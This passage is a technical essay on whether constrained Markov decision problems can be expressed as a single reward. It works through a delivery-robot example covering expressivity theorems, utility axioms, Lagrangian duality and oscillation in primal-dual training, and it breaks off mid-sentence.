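With a reward of 1 for arrival, the acceptable policies are those that score at least 0.98, but that threshold is a constraint added to the reward. An agent that only maximizes the reward will take the safe route every time, and each trip will take 10 minutes. Subramani and colleagues prove that a more flexible reward doesn't help, even one that assigns an arbitrary number to each complete run. To make an agent raise the probability of some run to a threshold, the reward has to be higher for that run than for others, so raising the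 probability past the threshold increases the expected reward further. No such reward can therefore express a goal that treats all probabilities above the threshold as equally good.

### What rewards and constraints can express

Abel and colleagues asked which sets of deterministic policies a reward can make exactly optimal. Their best-known counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one of the states. A version for the robot has two districts, A and B, with equally many orders, and the instruction "take the fast route in exactly one district". The four deterministic policies take the fast route in neither district, in A only, in B only, or in both. For any reward, the contributions of the two districts add up, so

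$$V_{\text{A only}}+V_{\text{B only}}=V_{\text{neither}}+V_{\text{both}}.$$

If the two policies on the left are optimal with value $v$, the values of the two on the right add up to $2v$. Neither value can exceed $v$, so both equal $v$, and the unacceptable policies are optimal along with the acceptable ones. Another example is an agent on a grid told to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

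They also consider a looser requirement, in which the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each scores higher than every unacceptable one. Rewards can express more sets of policies this way. For example, the equation above shows that "take the fast route in at most one district" fails the strict requirement, but it meets the looser one with a reward that subtracts a point for each use of the fast route. An agent that maximizes this reward will never take the fast route, so the looser requirement is useful mainly when any acceptable policy is as good as another.

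Such failures are common even in small problems. For each setting they tested, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the policies in a set became less alike. They also give an efficient test, which uses a linear program to look for a reward that gives all acceptable policies the same value and gives a lower value to their unacceptable neighbours, the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action. Checking the neighbours is enough because one can improve any policy to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, and a path that starts outside the acceptable set must pass through a neighbour to enter it.

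The limitation above concerns deterministic policies, so it is separate from the one that affects the coin. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, allows randomized policies and asks what constraints can add. The designer supplies a finite list of good policies and a finite list of bad ones. A set of constraints expresses the goal, without any maximization, if every good policy satisfies all of them and every bad policy breaks at least one.

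Miura proves two conditions, both about mixtures of occupancy measures:

- Some finite set of constraints expresses the goal exactly when no bad policy is a mixture of good ones. The number of constraints need not exceed the number of bad policies.
- A single reward with a single threshold expresses it exactly when no mixture of good policies coincides with a mixture of bad ones.

For "exactly one district", the average of the two good policies is also the average of the two bad ones, so no single threshold separates them. Two limits are enough to separate them. The fast route must account for at least a quarter and at most three quarters of all trips, and the good policies use it on half of their trips while the bad ones use it on none or all. Constraints always suffice if the lists contain only deterministic policies and no good and bad policy share an occupancy measure, because the occupancy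 measure of a deterministic policy is a corner of the set of possible ones, and a corner is never a mixture of other points.

Now suppose the fair coin is the only good policy, and "always safe" and "always fast" are the bad ones. The coin is a mixture of the two bad policies, so no reward separates it from them, even if a good policy only has to reach a threshold instead of maximizing the reward. Constraints can separate them, because neither bad policy is a mixture of good ones (the only such mixture is the coin itself). For example, the two requirements from the previous section, a 98% chance of arrival and an average time of at most 7 minutes, allow the coin and exclude both bad policies.

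Probability and expected-cost constraints also can't express every requirement. Suppose the operator of the two districts wants to forbid the policy that tosses a coin in each district. Its occupancy measure is exactly halfway between those of "A only" and "B only", so any such constraints that allow both of those policies also allow the coin-tossing policy.

### Ranking all policies

Skalse and Abate's main theorem covers any rule that ranks policies by their expected returns $V_1,\dots,V_k$ under several rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$. They call such a rule scalarizable if some single reward ranks all policies in the same order, and they prove that a weighted sum $w_1r_1+\dots+w_kr_k$ with fixed weights then gives that order too. So if no weighted sum gives the right ranking, no other single reward does either.

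To sketch the proof, suppose a reward $R$ gives the right ranking. If two policies have the same expected returns $V_1,\dots,V_k$, the goal ranks them equally, so they must also have the same value under $R$. Any movement in the space of occupancy measures that leaves every $V_i$ unchanged therefore leaves the value under $R$ unchanged. All of these quantities are linear, and a linear function that stays constant whenever $k$ others do is a weighted sum of those $k$, plus a constant that does not affect the ranking. Skalse and Abate compare this to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that, under certain assumptions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

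A corollary deals with constrained goals. Policies that miss the threshold $c$ on the first reward are ranked by how close they come to it. Policies that meet it rank above all of those, and among themselves they rank by the second reward. For the robot, with arrival first and speed second, the order runs like this:

| Rank | Probability of the fast route | Probability of arrival | Average time |
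|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/2 | 98% | 7 minutes |
| 2nd | 1/4 | 99% | 8.5 minutes |
| 3rd | 0 | 100% | 10 minutes |
| 4th | 3/4 | 97% | 5.5 minutes |
| Worst | 1 | 96% | 4 minutes |

Under any single reward, the policy's value changes at a constant rate as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, so it increases throughout, decreases throughout or stays constant. The required ranking increases up to $p = 1/2$ and then places every larger $p$ below all the earlier ones, so no single reward can produce it.

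The same reasoning works in general. The single reward would have to rank policies that miss the threshold as $r_1$ does and policies that meet it as $r_2$ does, but a linear function increases in the same direction everywhere. Skalse and Abate conclude that a constrained goal is not scalarizable, with three possible exceptions: the two rewards rank all policies identically, every policy meets the threshold, or no policy exceeds it. (In the last case, $r_1$ alone gives the ranking unless $r_2$ breaks ties between policies that reach the threshold exactly, which would make the goal not scalarizable.) They obtain similar results for maximizing the worst of several returns and for meeting as many thresholds as possible.

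This corollary doesn't depend on randomization. If the robot with five districts may fail on at most 1.6% of trips, one of the best policies is deterministic and takes the fast route in districts 1 and 2 only. A reward can make that policy the unique optimum, but no reward gives the full ranking.

### Limits of the result

A deterministic policy is easy to make uniquely optimal. Skalse and Abate's construction gives a reward of 0 for each action the policy prescribes and $-1$ for every other action. This proves that a suitable reward exists, but it is hardly a practical way to specify a goal, because the designer must already know the policy to write the reward down, which leaves little for the agent to find out.

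The theorems also assume a fixed environment. In Skalse and Abate's definition, the process with a single reward must have the same states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor as the original. Changing the discount factor wouldn't help the robot, because it makes only one decision per trip. Abel and colleagues likewise find that no choice of transition probabilities or discount factor makes a single reward work in their two-state example. Changing the states can help, as with the temperature reading in the previous section. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin before each trip and the robot's state includes the result. A reward of 0 for following the coin (fast on heads, safe on tails) and $-1$ for not following it then makes following it the only optimal policy.

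The face argument needs only that value is linear and that the corners are deterministic policies. It does not need discounting, so it also applies to long-run averages under the condition that Luo and Pappas assume. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the study of faces to more general processes that eventually end, with and without constraints.

This result does require the objective to be linear in the occupancy measure. If the objective is curved, a randomized policy can be the only optimum. For the robot, one such objective is $-(p - 1/2)^2$, whose only maximum is at the fair coin, $p = 1/2$. In *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) develop learning algorithms for objectives of this kind, which include imitating an expert's occupancy measure and exploring as evenly as possible. They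 point out that such an objective generally can't be written as the expected sum of any fixed reward, so their algorithms compute a new reward from the current policy's occupancy measure at every iteration.

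## The case that one reward is enough for any coherent goal

No single reward makes flipping a fair coin the delivery robot's only optimal policy, and none ranks all policies as the 98% limit does. A defender of the reward hypothesis can accept both results and object to the goal instead. On this view, any coherent goal can be expressed as a single reward, and an operator who asks for a 98% chance of arrival hasn't finished working out what they want.

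*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the broadest version of the view. It proposes that maximizing reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. It acknowledges that agents often have several objectives, but holds that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) quotes this passage and disputes it. *Reward is enough* also treats methods for multiple objectives as solutions to special cases, which a general solution to reward maximization would cover. This assumes that constrained goals are special cases of reward maximization. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that they are not, at least when the reward stays fixed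 over time. A defender of the view therefore needs to argue that the goals such a reward cannot express are not worth having.

### Five conditions on a goal

The most careful basis for such an argument is the theorem by Bowling and colleagues, introduced earlier, on when a Markov reward (one that depends only on the latest step) can match a person's preferences. The table lists the theorem's five axioms. In it, A, B and C are probability distributions over histories, and a history is a full record of what the agent observed and did.

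| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two distributions, the person prefers one or considers them equally good. |
| Transitivity | Someone who rates A at least as highly as B, and B at least as highly as C, rates A at least as highly as C. |
| Independence | Someone who prefers A to B still prefers "A or C, on a coin toss" to "B or C, on the same toss", whatever C is and however biased the coin. |
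| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step. |

The first four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. All four hold if and only if each history can be assigned a utility $u$ such that the person always prefers the distribution with the higher expected utility.

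The fifth axiom splits this utility into rewards for single steps. Write $t\cdot A$ for step $t$ followed by $A$. In terms of utility, the axiom is

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)].$$

Now let $B$ be the empty history, whose utility we can set to 0, and write $r(t)$ for the utility of step $t$ alone. The equation becomes

$$u(t\cdot A)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(A),$$

which is a reward for the step plus the discounted value of everything after it. (Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without numbers. They compare strengths of preference through mixtures: A beats B by as much as C beats D exactly when an even mixture of A and D is as good as an even mixture of B and C.)

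If a goal breaks only the fifth axiom, an engineer can often make it expressible as a reward by giving the agent memory. In the two-state example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, the agent must use each action in exactly one state, so the right action in the second state depends on what it did in the first. Once the state includes the earlier action, a reward can express the goal. Memory doesn't help with the robot's arrival limit, which breaks independence and continuity, because without those two axioms no suitable utility exists, even over complete histories.

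### How the arrival limit breaks independence and continuity

The operator prefers the safe route to the fast one because the fast route's 96% chance of arrival is below the limit. Independence requires that preference to stay the same when each route is mixed half-and-half with the safe route. Mixing the safe route with itself leaves the safe route, which takes 10 minutes. Mixing the fast route with the safe one gives the fair coin, which averages 7 minutes and arrives 98% of the time. The operator prefers the coin, so the preference reverses and violates independence.

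Anyone who strictly prefers a mixture to both of its ingredients violates independence. If someone rates the safe route at least as highly as the fast one, then by independence, mixing each with the safe route preserves the order, so the safe route is at least as good as a coin flip between the two. If they instead rate the fast route at least as highly, mixing each with the fast route shows that the fast route is at least as good as the coin flip.

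The operator ranks the coin first, the safe route second and the fast route third. Continuity therefore requires some mixture of the coin and the fast route to be exactly as good as the safe route. If the mixture uses the fast route with probability $q$ and the coin otherwise, the robot arrives with probability $0.98-0.02q$. Any $q$ above 0 breaks the limit, which makes the mixture worse than the safe route. At $q=0$ the mixture is just the coin, which is better than the safe route. Since no value of $q$ makes the two equal, the operator's ranking violates continuity.

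Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent chooses left or right twice, producing one of four histories. It must maximize one total while keeping the expected value of another at or above zero. An option that meets this limit beats one that doesn't, but the order reverses when both are mixed equally with the history "right, right". (This independence example works only if "right, right" meets the limit, but their continuity example, as printed, treats that history as breaking it. The robot's version avoids the problem.) They conclude that constrained MDPs "do not always respect our notion of 'goals and purposes'".

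Giving up continuity alone would not justify randomizing. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on Melvin Hausner's 1954 result that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence correspond to a list of utilities in order of priority, where a lower one matters only if all the higher ones tie. The paper's "Safety First" axiom describes one such case, an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. A robot that puts arrival first and speed second in this way always takes the safe route, because its chance of arriving is 100% rather than 98%.

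With ordinary discounting, such priorities never require randomization. The policies that maximize the top reward form a face of the polytope, the ones among them that maximize the next reward form a face of that face, and so on. The last face still has a corner, which corresponds to a deterministic policy. Anyone who wants to defend the need for randomization therefore has to reject the independence axiom.

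### Why independence seems reasonable

The theorem is an equivalence, so it doesn't settle whether the constrained goal is incoherent or the reward hypothesis is false. Anyone who defends the hypothesis needs a separate reason to accept the axioms.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, give an argument for independence. Suppose the coin has landed but nobody has looked at it. If it shows heads, the robot takes the safe route whatever the operator decides. If it shows tails, the robot takes the route the operator chooses, and the operator prefers safe to fast. Choosing "safe" is therefore at least as good in both cases, yet the 98% goal favours choosing "fast".

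In an appendix, Bowling and colleagues add a weaker requirement, which they call sequential consistency, that the ranking of two ways to continue should not depend on pasts that might have happened but didn't. They grant that someone might reject independence, but find sequential consistency "much more difficult to reject". Constrained MDPs violate it too. Suppose the coin shows tails and the robot is about to leave by the fast route. An operator who applies the 98% limit afresh to this trip will call the robot back and send it by the safe route. If the operator does this every time, every trip takes 10 minutes and tossing the coin saves no time. The operator saves three minutes on average only by sticking to a plan that the limit would forbid if applied after the toss.

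The operator can answer that the limit applies to the policy as a whole. On other trips the coin shows heads, and those trips provide the margin that this one uses. This is reasonable for a company that makes thousands of deliveries and has to account for its overall failure rate. It is much less convincing for someone sending a single parcel, since the coin came up tails and there are no other trips to offset the risk.

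### The threshold as a hidden price

The defender also proposes asking the operator how bad a failed delivery is. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that builds a reward from a person's preferences by searching for break-even points. For the robot, the operator only has to say what chance of arriving in 4 minutes, with failure otherwise, would be exactly as good as a certain arrival in 10.

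If the operator's answer is $q$, then on a scale where arriving in 4 minutes has utility 1 and failing has utility 0, a certain arrival in 10 minutes has utility $q$. The safe route therefore has expected utility $q$, and the fast route has expected utility 0.96. The operator should always use the safe route if $q$ is above 0.96 and always use the fast route if $q$ is below 0.96.

The answer also determines a penalty for failure, measured in minutes. An answer of 94% corresponds to a penalty of 100 minutes per failure, because saving 6 minutes then offsets a 6% risk of failure. An answer of 97% corresponds to 200 minutes, and 96% to 150 minutes, which is the same break-even point as the 150-point bonus in the previous section. A deterministic policy is optimal whatever the penalty.

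Szepesvári similarly describes multipliers as conversion factors that merge several rewards into one, but objects that maximizing the merged reward may not return the constrained optimum. A defender of the single reward can reply that if the operator really cares about how bad a failure is, the constrained optimum was the wrong policy to look for.

The limit also implies a strange trade-off between time and failures. Over 10,000 trips, the coin sends about 5,000 by the fast route, which saves 30,000 minutes and causes 200 failures on average. The operator accepts this trade, at 150 minutes saved per failure, but would refuse any policy that averaged 201 failures, however much time it saved. A customer whose parcel goes missing is no worse off because 200 others have gone missing too. Unless something else happens at 200 failures, it is hard to see why the time saving needed to justify one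 more failure should jump from at most 150 minutes to infinity.

### Replies to the hidden-price argument

Sometimes crossing the threshold does have a consequence. Suppose a regulator licenses only robots that arrive with probability at least 98%. The operator may consider a failure as bad as a 100-minute delay and prefer the fast route every time, but would lose the licence by always using it. The defender can ask where the regulator got the number, and perhaps it came from a rough estimate of the harm failures do to the public. Even then, the limit is still part of the operator's problem.

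A shared budget can have a similar effect. If the company's staff can trace 200 missing parcels a year, the 201st may cost far more than the 200th because nobody is free to look for it. This extra cost depends on how many parcels actually go missing, not on the average number the policy would lose, so a reward can express it if the robot's state includes the count so far.

In another argument, from biology, Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals have many drives, such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, which act on different timescales and change in importance with the situation. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon agree with the conclusion but reject part of the argument. They note that a fixed formula can combine many drives into one number, and that the state can record whatever changes the drives' weights. But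 they argue that a drive with lethal limits is a criterion to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximize. Their example, an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget", is a constrained MDP.

The example is weaker than the regulator's licence. Overheating kills an animal when its actual temperature passes a limit, whereas a survival budget limits the probability of dying. There is no obvious reason why natural selection would make a 2.1% risk unacceptable but put no penalty on a 2% risk. It plausibly trades risk against offspring at some rate, which amounts to a penalty per unit of risk. Hamidi and Deacon say they do not contest the reward hypothesis "on its own terms".

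Other critics dispute the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) stresses that a designer who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask each time whether that is appropriate. David Abel also co-wrote the theorem with Bowling. Someone may regard happiness and justice as incomparable, for example, which violates completeness. This doesn't help the robot's operator, whose ranking of policies is complete. The paper's example against independence, the Allais paradox, is more relevant.

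In the usual version of the paradox, many people prefer a certain \$1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of \$1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain \$1 million to prefer the 11% chance as well. Bowling and colleagues reply to such evidence that people's behavior is separate from the goals they would state rationally. This defends the theorem, but it doesn't show that people who stand by both choices after reflection are making a mistake.

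*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) applies the independence axiom only to chance in the environment. An agent that chooses for itself keeps the ability to adapt, which Pitis treats as valuable, and separate axioms govern its choices. These axioms lead to an objective that adds a bonus for spreading probability over several actions. The best policy then takes each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ is the action's value and $\beta$ controls how strongly the agent favours better actions. With a penalty of 150 minutes for a failure, the two routes have equal value, so the robot takes each with probability 1/2.

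However, the robot would be randomizing for a different reason, since the formula doesn't include the arrival limit. The constrained goal also violates the narrower axiom. If a dispatcher tosses the coin and tells the robot which route to take, the randomness comes from the robot's environment, and the operator still prefers the toss to either route alone. So Pitis shows that the scope of independence is debatable, but a defender of the arrival limit would have to restrict the axiom further.

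Finally, the right weighting of the objectives may exist even if the engineer can't state it. Vamplew and colleagues observe that describing a squirrel as maximizing its survival does little to help someone design a reward that produces squirrel-like behaviour. Most engineers who build self-driving cars are not ethicists or lawyers, and other people may be responsible for how the car trades travel time against expected harm. Keeping the objectives separate lets those people see the options and choose among them. A defender of a single reward can accept this and still hold that whoever makes the choice should end up with a weighting. But until someone has settled on one, a limit may be the most reliable instruction available.

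### Telling a goal from a proxy

Changing the trade-off can show whether a threshold stands for a fixed exchange rate between failures and minutes. Suppose roadworks lengthen the safe route from 10 minutes to 60. The fast route now saves 56 minutes per trip, or 1,400 minutes for each failure. If the operator chose 98% because a failure seemed about as bad as losing 150 minutes, they should now drop the limit and always use the fast route. If they would keep the limit no matter how much time the fast route saved, it doesn't stand for a fixed exchange rate.

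Under the constrained goal, the operator would not give up any time to raise the probability of arrival from 98% to 99%, because only speed matters once the robot meets the limit. An operator who would accept even ten extra seconds per trip for that improvement is willing to trade time for fewer failures, and the objective should include that tradeoff whether or not the limit stays.

Whether a single reward is enough depends on what triggers the consequences of failure. If the company refunds each customer whose parcel goes missing, each failure has a price and a single reward is enough. If a contract imposes a penalty when more than 200 parcels go missing in a year, a single reward can still express that threshold by taking the running count into account. But if a regulator estimates the robot's failure probability before granting a licence, the requirement applies to the policy itself.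 Two robots could then have identical delivery records but only one get a licence, so no reward based on those records can capture the requirement. If nobody can trace the 98% to a rule of this kind, it is more likely to be a rough substitute for a price on each missing parcel.

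## The case for weighted penalties, and where they lose the intended policy

An operator who has to meet the 98% limit, perhaps because a regulator checks it, can still use a penalty on failures to look for the best policy. The operator then calculates the penalty instead of basing it on how bad a failure seems. There are good reasons to work this way, but for the delivery robot, the calculation gives a meaningful penalty and the right average time without giving the right policy.

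### The Lagrangian and the dual problem

The general problem is to maximize $V^\pi(r_0,\mu)$ while keeping each $V^\pi(r_i,\mu)$ at or above its threshold $\theta_i$. The Lagrangian moves the limits into the objective, each with a multiplier $\lambda_i\ge0$ as its price:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V^\pi(r_0,\mu)+\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\left[V^\pi(r_i,\mu)-\theta_i\right]$$

Suppose an opponent sees the policy, then chooses the multipliers to make $L$ as low as possible. If the policy breaks a limit, one of the brackets is negative, and the opponent can make $L$ arbitrarily low by putting a large enough multiplier on it. If the policy meets every limit, the opponent can do no better than set all the multipliers to 0, which leaves $V^\pi(r_0,\mu)$. So solving the constrained problem means choosing the policy that does best against this opponent.

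The dual problem reverses the order, so that the multipliers come first and the policy responds to them:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}D(\lambda),\qquad D(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$$

With the multipliers fixed, $L$ is the expected return under the single reward $r_0+\sum_i\lambda_ir_i$, minus a constant, so computing $D(\lambda)$ means solving an ordinary MDP. The result is never below the best constrained value, because the bracketed terms in $L$ are nonnegative for any policy that meets the limits. The dual problem is to find the lowest of these upper bounds.

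For the robot, time is a cost, so maximizing and minimizing trade places. If it takes the fast route with probability $p$ and each failure costs $\lambda$ minutes, the Lagrangian is

$$10-6p+\lambda(0.04p-0.02)=10-0.02\lambda+(0.04\lambda-6)\,p.$$

The robot chooses $p$ to minimize this. Its choice depends on the sign of $0.04\lambda-6$, which is zero when $\lambda$ is 150 minutes.

| Price of a failure (minutes) | Best response | Lowest value of the Lagrangian |
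|---|---|---|
| 0 | fast route only | 4 |
| 100 | fast route only | 6 |
| 149 | fast route only | 6.98 |
| 150 | any mixture | 7 |
| 151 | safe route only | 6.98 |
| 200 | safe route only | 6 |

Each number in the last column is a lower bound on the average time of any policy within the limit. The highest bound, at a penalty weight of 150, is 7 minutes, which equals the average time of the fair-coin policy.

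### Why there is no duality gap

There is no duality gap when the dual problem and the original have the same optimal value. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, credit a 2019 paper by Paternain and others with proving that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap. The result isn't obvious, because the Lagrangian is not in general concave in the policy's action probabilities, and most theorems of this kind need concavity.

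Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its failure probability on the horizontal axis and its average time on the vertical axis. The safe route is at $(0,10)$ and the fast route at $(0.04,4)$, and their mixtures fill the segment between them. For each penalty weight $\lambda$, one line with slope $-\lambda$ touches the achievable points from below, and its height at the failure limit of 0.02 is the minimum of the Lagrangian. In any finite MDP the achievable points form a convex polytope, so for some $\lambda$ the line touches it at the constrained optimum. The height of that line at the limit is the lowest average time that meets the limit.

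Now suppose the operator allows only deterministic policies, so only the two end points remain. The same lines touch them, so the dual problem still gives 7 minutes. But the best deterministic policy within the limit takes 10 minutes, which leaves a gap of 3 minutes that doesn't exist when the robot can randomize.

### What a price is good for

The multiplier measures how fast the best average time falls as the failure limit is loosened. If the operator tolerated failures on 3% of trips instead of 2%, the best average time would fall from 7 minutes to 5.5, a saving of 1.5 minutes for one percentage point, or 150 minutes per failure. An operator who thinks avoiding a failure is worth far less than 150 minutes can use this figure to argue for a looser limit with the regulator. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues,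 2026) uses the multiplier in the same way, to bound how much an agent could gain from a looser limit.

An engineer can also bound the multiplier before searching for it, using a known result that Ding and colleagues use. For any policy that meets the limit with some margin, the multiplier is at most the policy's loss relative to the constrained optimum, divided by that margin. The safe route is 3 minutes slower than the coin and has a margin of 0.02, so the bound is $3/0.02=150$, which in this example is the multiplier's exact value.

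Weighted penalties are practical because any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the robot once the penalty weights are fixed. The linear program requires the transition probabilities and a variable for every state-action pair, but a learning algorithm with a neural network requires neither. The engineer doesn't have to guess the penalty weights either. The dual problem is convex and has only one variable per limit, so a simple rule can find them by raising a penalty weight when the policy breaks its limit and lowering it when there is room to spare. Primal-dual methods alternate these changes with improvements to the policy.

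In larger problems, the right penalty can also determine most of the decisions. Suppose the robot serves five equally busy districts. The fast route fails on 4% of trips in every district and saves 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 minutes respectively. With a penalty of 150 minutes per failure, the risk of failure adds an expected 6 minutes to each fast trip. The robot therefore takes the safe route in the first two districts and the fast route in the last two, and the third is a tie. The optimal constrained policy makes the same four choices and randomizes between the two routes in the third district.

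If the engineer raises the penalty to 151, the third district gets the safe route. The robot then fails on 1.6% of trips and takes 0.6 minutes longer on average than the constrained optimum. With 500 such districts instead of five, giving up randomization in one of them would make very little difference. This is a strong argument for penalties in problems made up of many small decisions.

When the constrained optimum is deterministic, optimizing with a weighted penalty can find it. With a threshold of 96%, for example, the best policy is to always take the fast route, and any penalty weight below 150 makes this policy the only optimum.

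### The right value and the wrong policy

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, at the right multiplier, every optimal policy of the constrained problem is also optimal for the penalized one. An optimal constrained policy meets the limits, so its Lagrangian is at least its value, which is the constrained optimum. Because there is no duality gap, no policy has a Lagrangian higher than the constrained optimum.

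A policy that is optimal for the weighted penalty does not necessarily solve the constrained problem. At a penalty weight of 150, the coin-flip policy is optimal, but so is every other policy, as follows from the face argument. Ding and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for treating the constrained problem as an ordinary MDP once the multiplier is known.

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári compares the situation to rock, paper, scissors. If Alice knows that Bob plays each move with equal probability, all her strategies win equally often. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and beat her. Her only safe strategy is the one that gives Bob no reason to change. Similarly, a policy that is optimal at the right multiplier solves the constrained problem only if an opponent choosing the multiplier would have no reason to change it. This requires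 the policy to meet every limit, and to meet exactly any limit whose multiplier is positive.

For the robot, this extra condition singles out $p=1/2$. However, it is just the original limit again, and the penalized reward doesn't enforce it.

Setting the penalty weight more accurately doesn't help either, because the policy gets no closer to the randomized one as the weight approaches 150.

### The monitoring problem

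Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that monitors two places, $R_1$ and $R_2$, from a base, $R_0$. At the base, it must move to one of the two places. At either place, it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each place and as much of the rest as possible at the base. One optimal policy chooses between the two available actions with equal probability in every location, so the agent spends a third of its time in each.

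The penalized reward is 1 for each step at the base, $\lambda_1$ for each step at $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step at $R_2$, minus a constant. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the base at every opportunity. It then spends half its time there and half at $R_1$ and $R_2$ combined, where the constraints require two thirds. If $\lambda_1$ is above 1 and larger than $\lambda_2$, the agent stays at $R_1$ forever, and likewise at $R_2$ with the multipliers reversed.

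At $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$, the dual problem has the correct optimal value. Every step earns 1 wherever the agent is, and subtracting a third for each of the two thresholds leaves a third, the largest share of time that the agent can spend at the base. But all policies earn the same reward, so every policy is optimal, even staying at $R_1$ forever. Training on this reward therefore can't favor the intended policy, and finding it among the tied policies is as hard as solving the original problem.

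### Why training oscillates

Suppose the engineer adjusts the robot's penalty per failure after each large batch of trips, by 100 times the difference between the failure rate and 2%. At a penalty of 149, the robot takes the fast route and fails on 4% of trips, so the penalty rises by $100\times0.02=2$ to 151. The robot then takes the safe route and never fails, so the penalty falls back to 149, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Smaller adjustments keep the penalty closer to 150, but the policy still switches entirely from one route to the other.

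Averaged over many batches, the robot takes the fast route half the time, as intended. But when training stops, the engineer has to keep the current policy, and neither of the two policies that training alternates between is the right one.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed the same behaviour in the monitoring problem. They ran a primal-dual method for 400,000 rollouts of 10 steps each. The multiplier for $R_1$ passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000, because the agent had to relearn what to do. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger. They solve this by continuing to update the multiplier while the agent is in use, so that the switching produces the right averages.

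Szepesvári found that the outcome can depend on whether the policy or the multiplier changes faster. His simulation has one state and two actions. The first action costs 1 and the second costs nothing, but the agent must take the first with probability $x$ of at least 1/2. The Lagrangian is

$$x+\lambda\left(\tfrac12-x\right),$$

so the right multiplier is 1 and the right policy is $x=1/2$. At the $k$th update, one variable moves with a step size of $1/k$ and the other with the larger step size $1/\sqrt{k}$.

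When the multiplier changed more slowly than the policy, $x$ kept oscillating between 0 and 1, because the policy had time to adapt fully to each multiplier and the best response to almost any multiplier is deterministic. When the policy changed more slowly, $x$ settled at 1/2, because the multiplier reacted first. It rose while $x$ was below 1/2 and fell while $x$ was above it, which pushed the policy back towards 1/2.

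According to Szepesvári, nearly all the papers that used two step sizes for constrained MDPs updated the multiplier more slowly than the policy, which is the wrong choice here. Updating the policy more slowly does fix the problem, because it returns a single randomized policy. But he had not seen a complete analysis of this method, and he found its slow convergence worrying even in this tiny example.

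### Averaging the policies

The oscillating policies are right on average, so one can keep them all and use their average. Zahavy and colleagues build a general method on this idea by treating learning as a game between two players. In each round, one player sets the reward and the other, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, looks for a policy that does well on it. The first player then changes the reward in response. With suitable algorithms for both players, the average of the occupancy measures approaches an optimal one, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds.

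The method also works for curved objectives, such as minimizing $(p-1/2)^2$ for the robot. The next reward favours the fast route if the robot has taken it on fewer than half of the trips so far, and the safe route if it has taken the fast one on more than half. Each round's reward has a deterministic optimum, but the running share of fast trips approaches 1/2. With hard limits, the player who sets the reward has to change the multiplier gradually, because the harshest response to a policy that breaks a limit would be an infinite multiplier, which is useless for training.

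Ordinary reward maximization can solve constrained problems, as long as the reward keeps changing and the engineer uses the average of the policies rather than the last one.

An average is awkward to use, though, because the engineer has to store every policy from training and pick one at random when the agent is deployed (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*). The limit then holds only on average over that draw. In the robot's case, half of the stored policies take the fast route every time. Averaging the weights of the neural networks doesn't solve the storage problem, because the resulting network generally doesn't represent the average policy.

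Even averaging the action probabilities of two policies can break a constraint. Suppose, for example, that the cart's expected discounted number of crossings may be at most 1/4. Its best policy crosses from West with probability 1/3, and the occupancy measure of that policy is the equal mixture of those for "never cross" and "cross from West, then stay". Averaging the action probabilities of these two policies instead gives a policy that crosses from West with probability 1/2. Its expected discounted number of crossings is 1/3, which exceeds the limit.

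Many guarantees still concern averages. Zaccaria and colleagues published one in October 2026 for agents that see only part of their surroundings. It bounds the average loss and constraint violation over the policies produced during training, so it doesn't guarantee that the final policy is good.

### Making the optimum unique

Another repair is to add a small bonus for randomness, like the one in Pitis's objective, so that the tied policies no longer have equal value. The usual bonus is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is zero for a deterministic choice and largest when all actions are equally likely. With a weight of $\tau$ on the entropy, the robot's best response to a price $\lambda$ is

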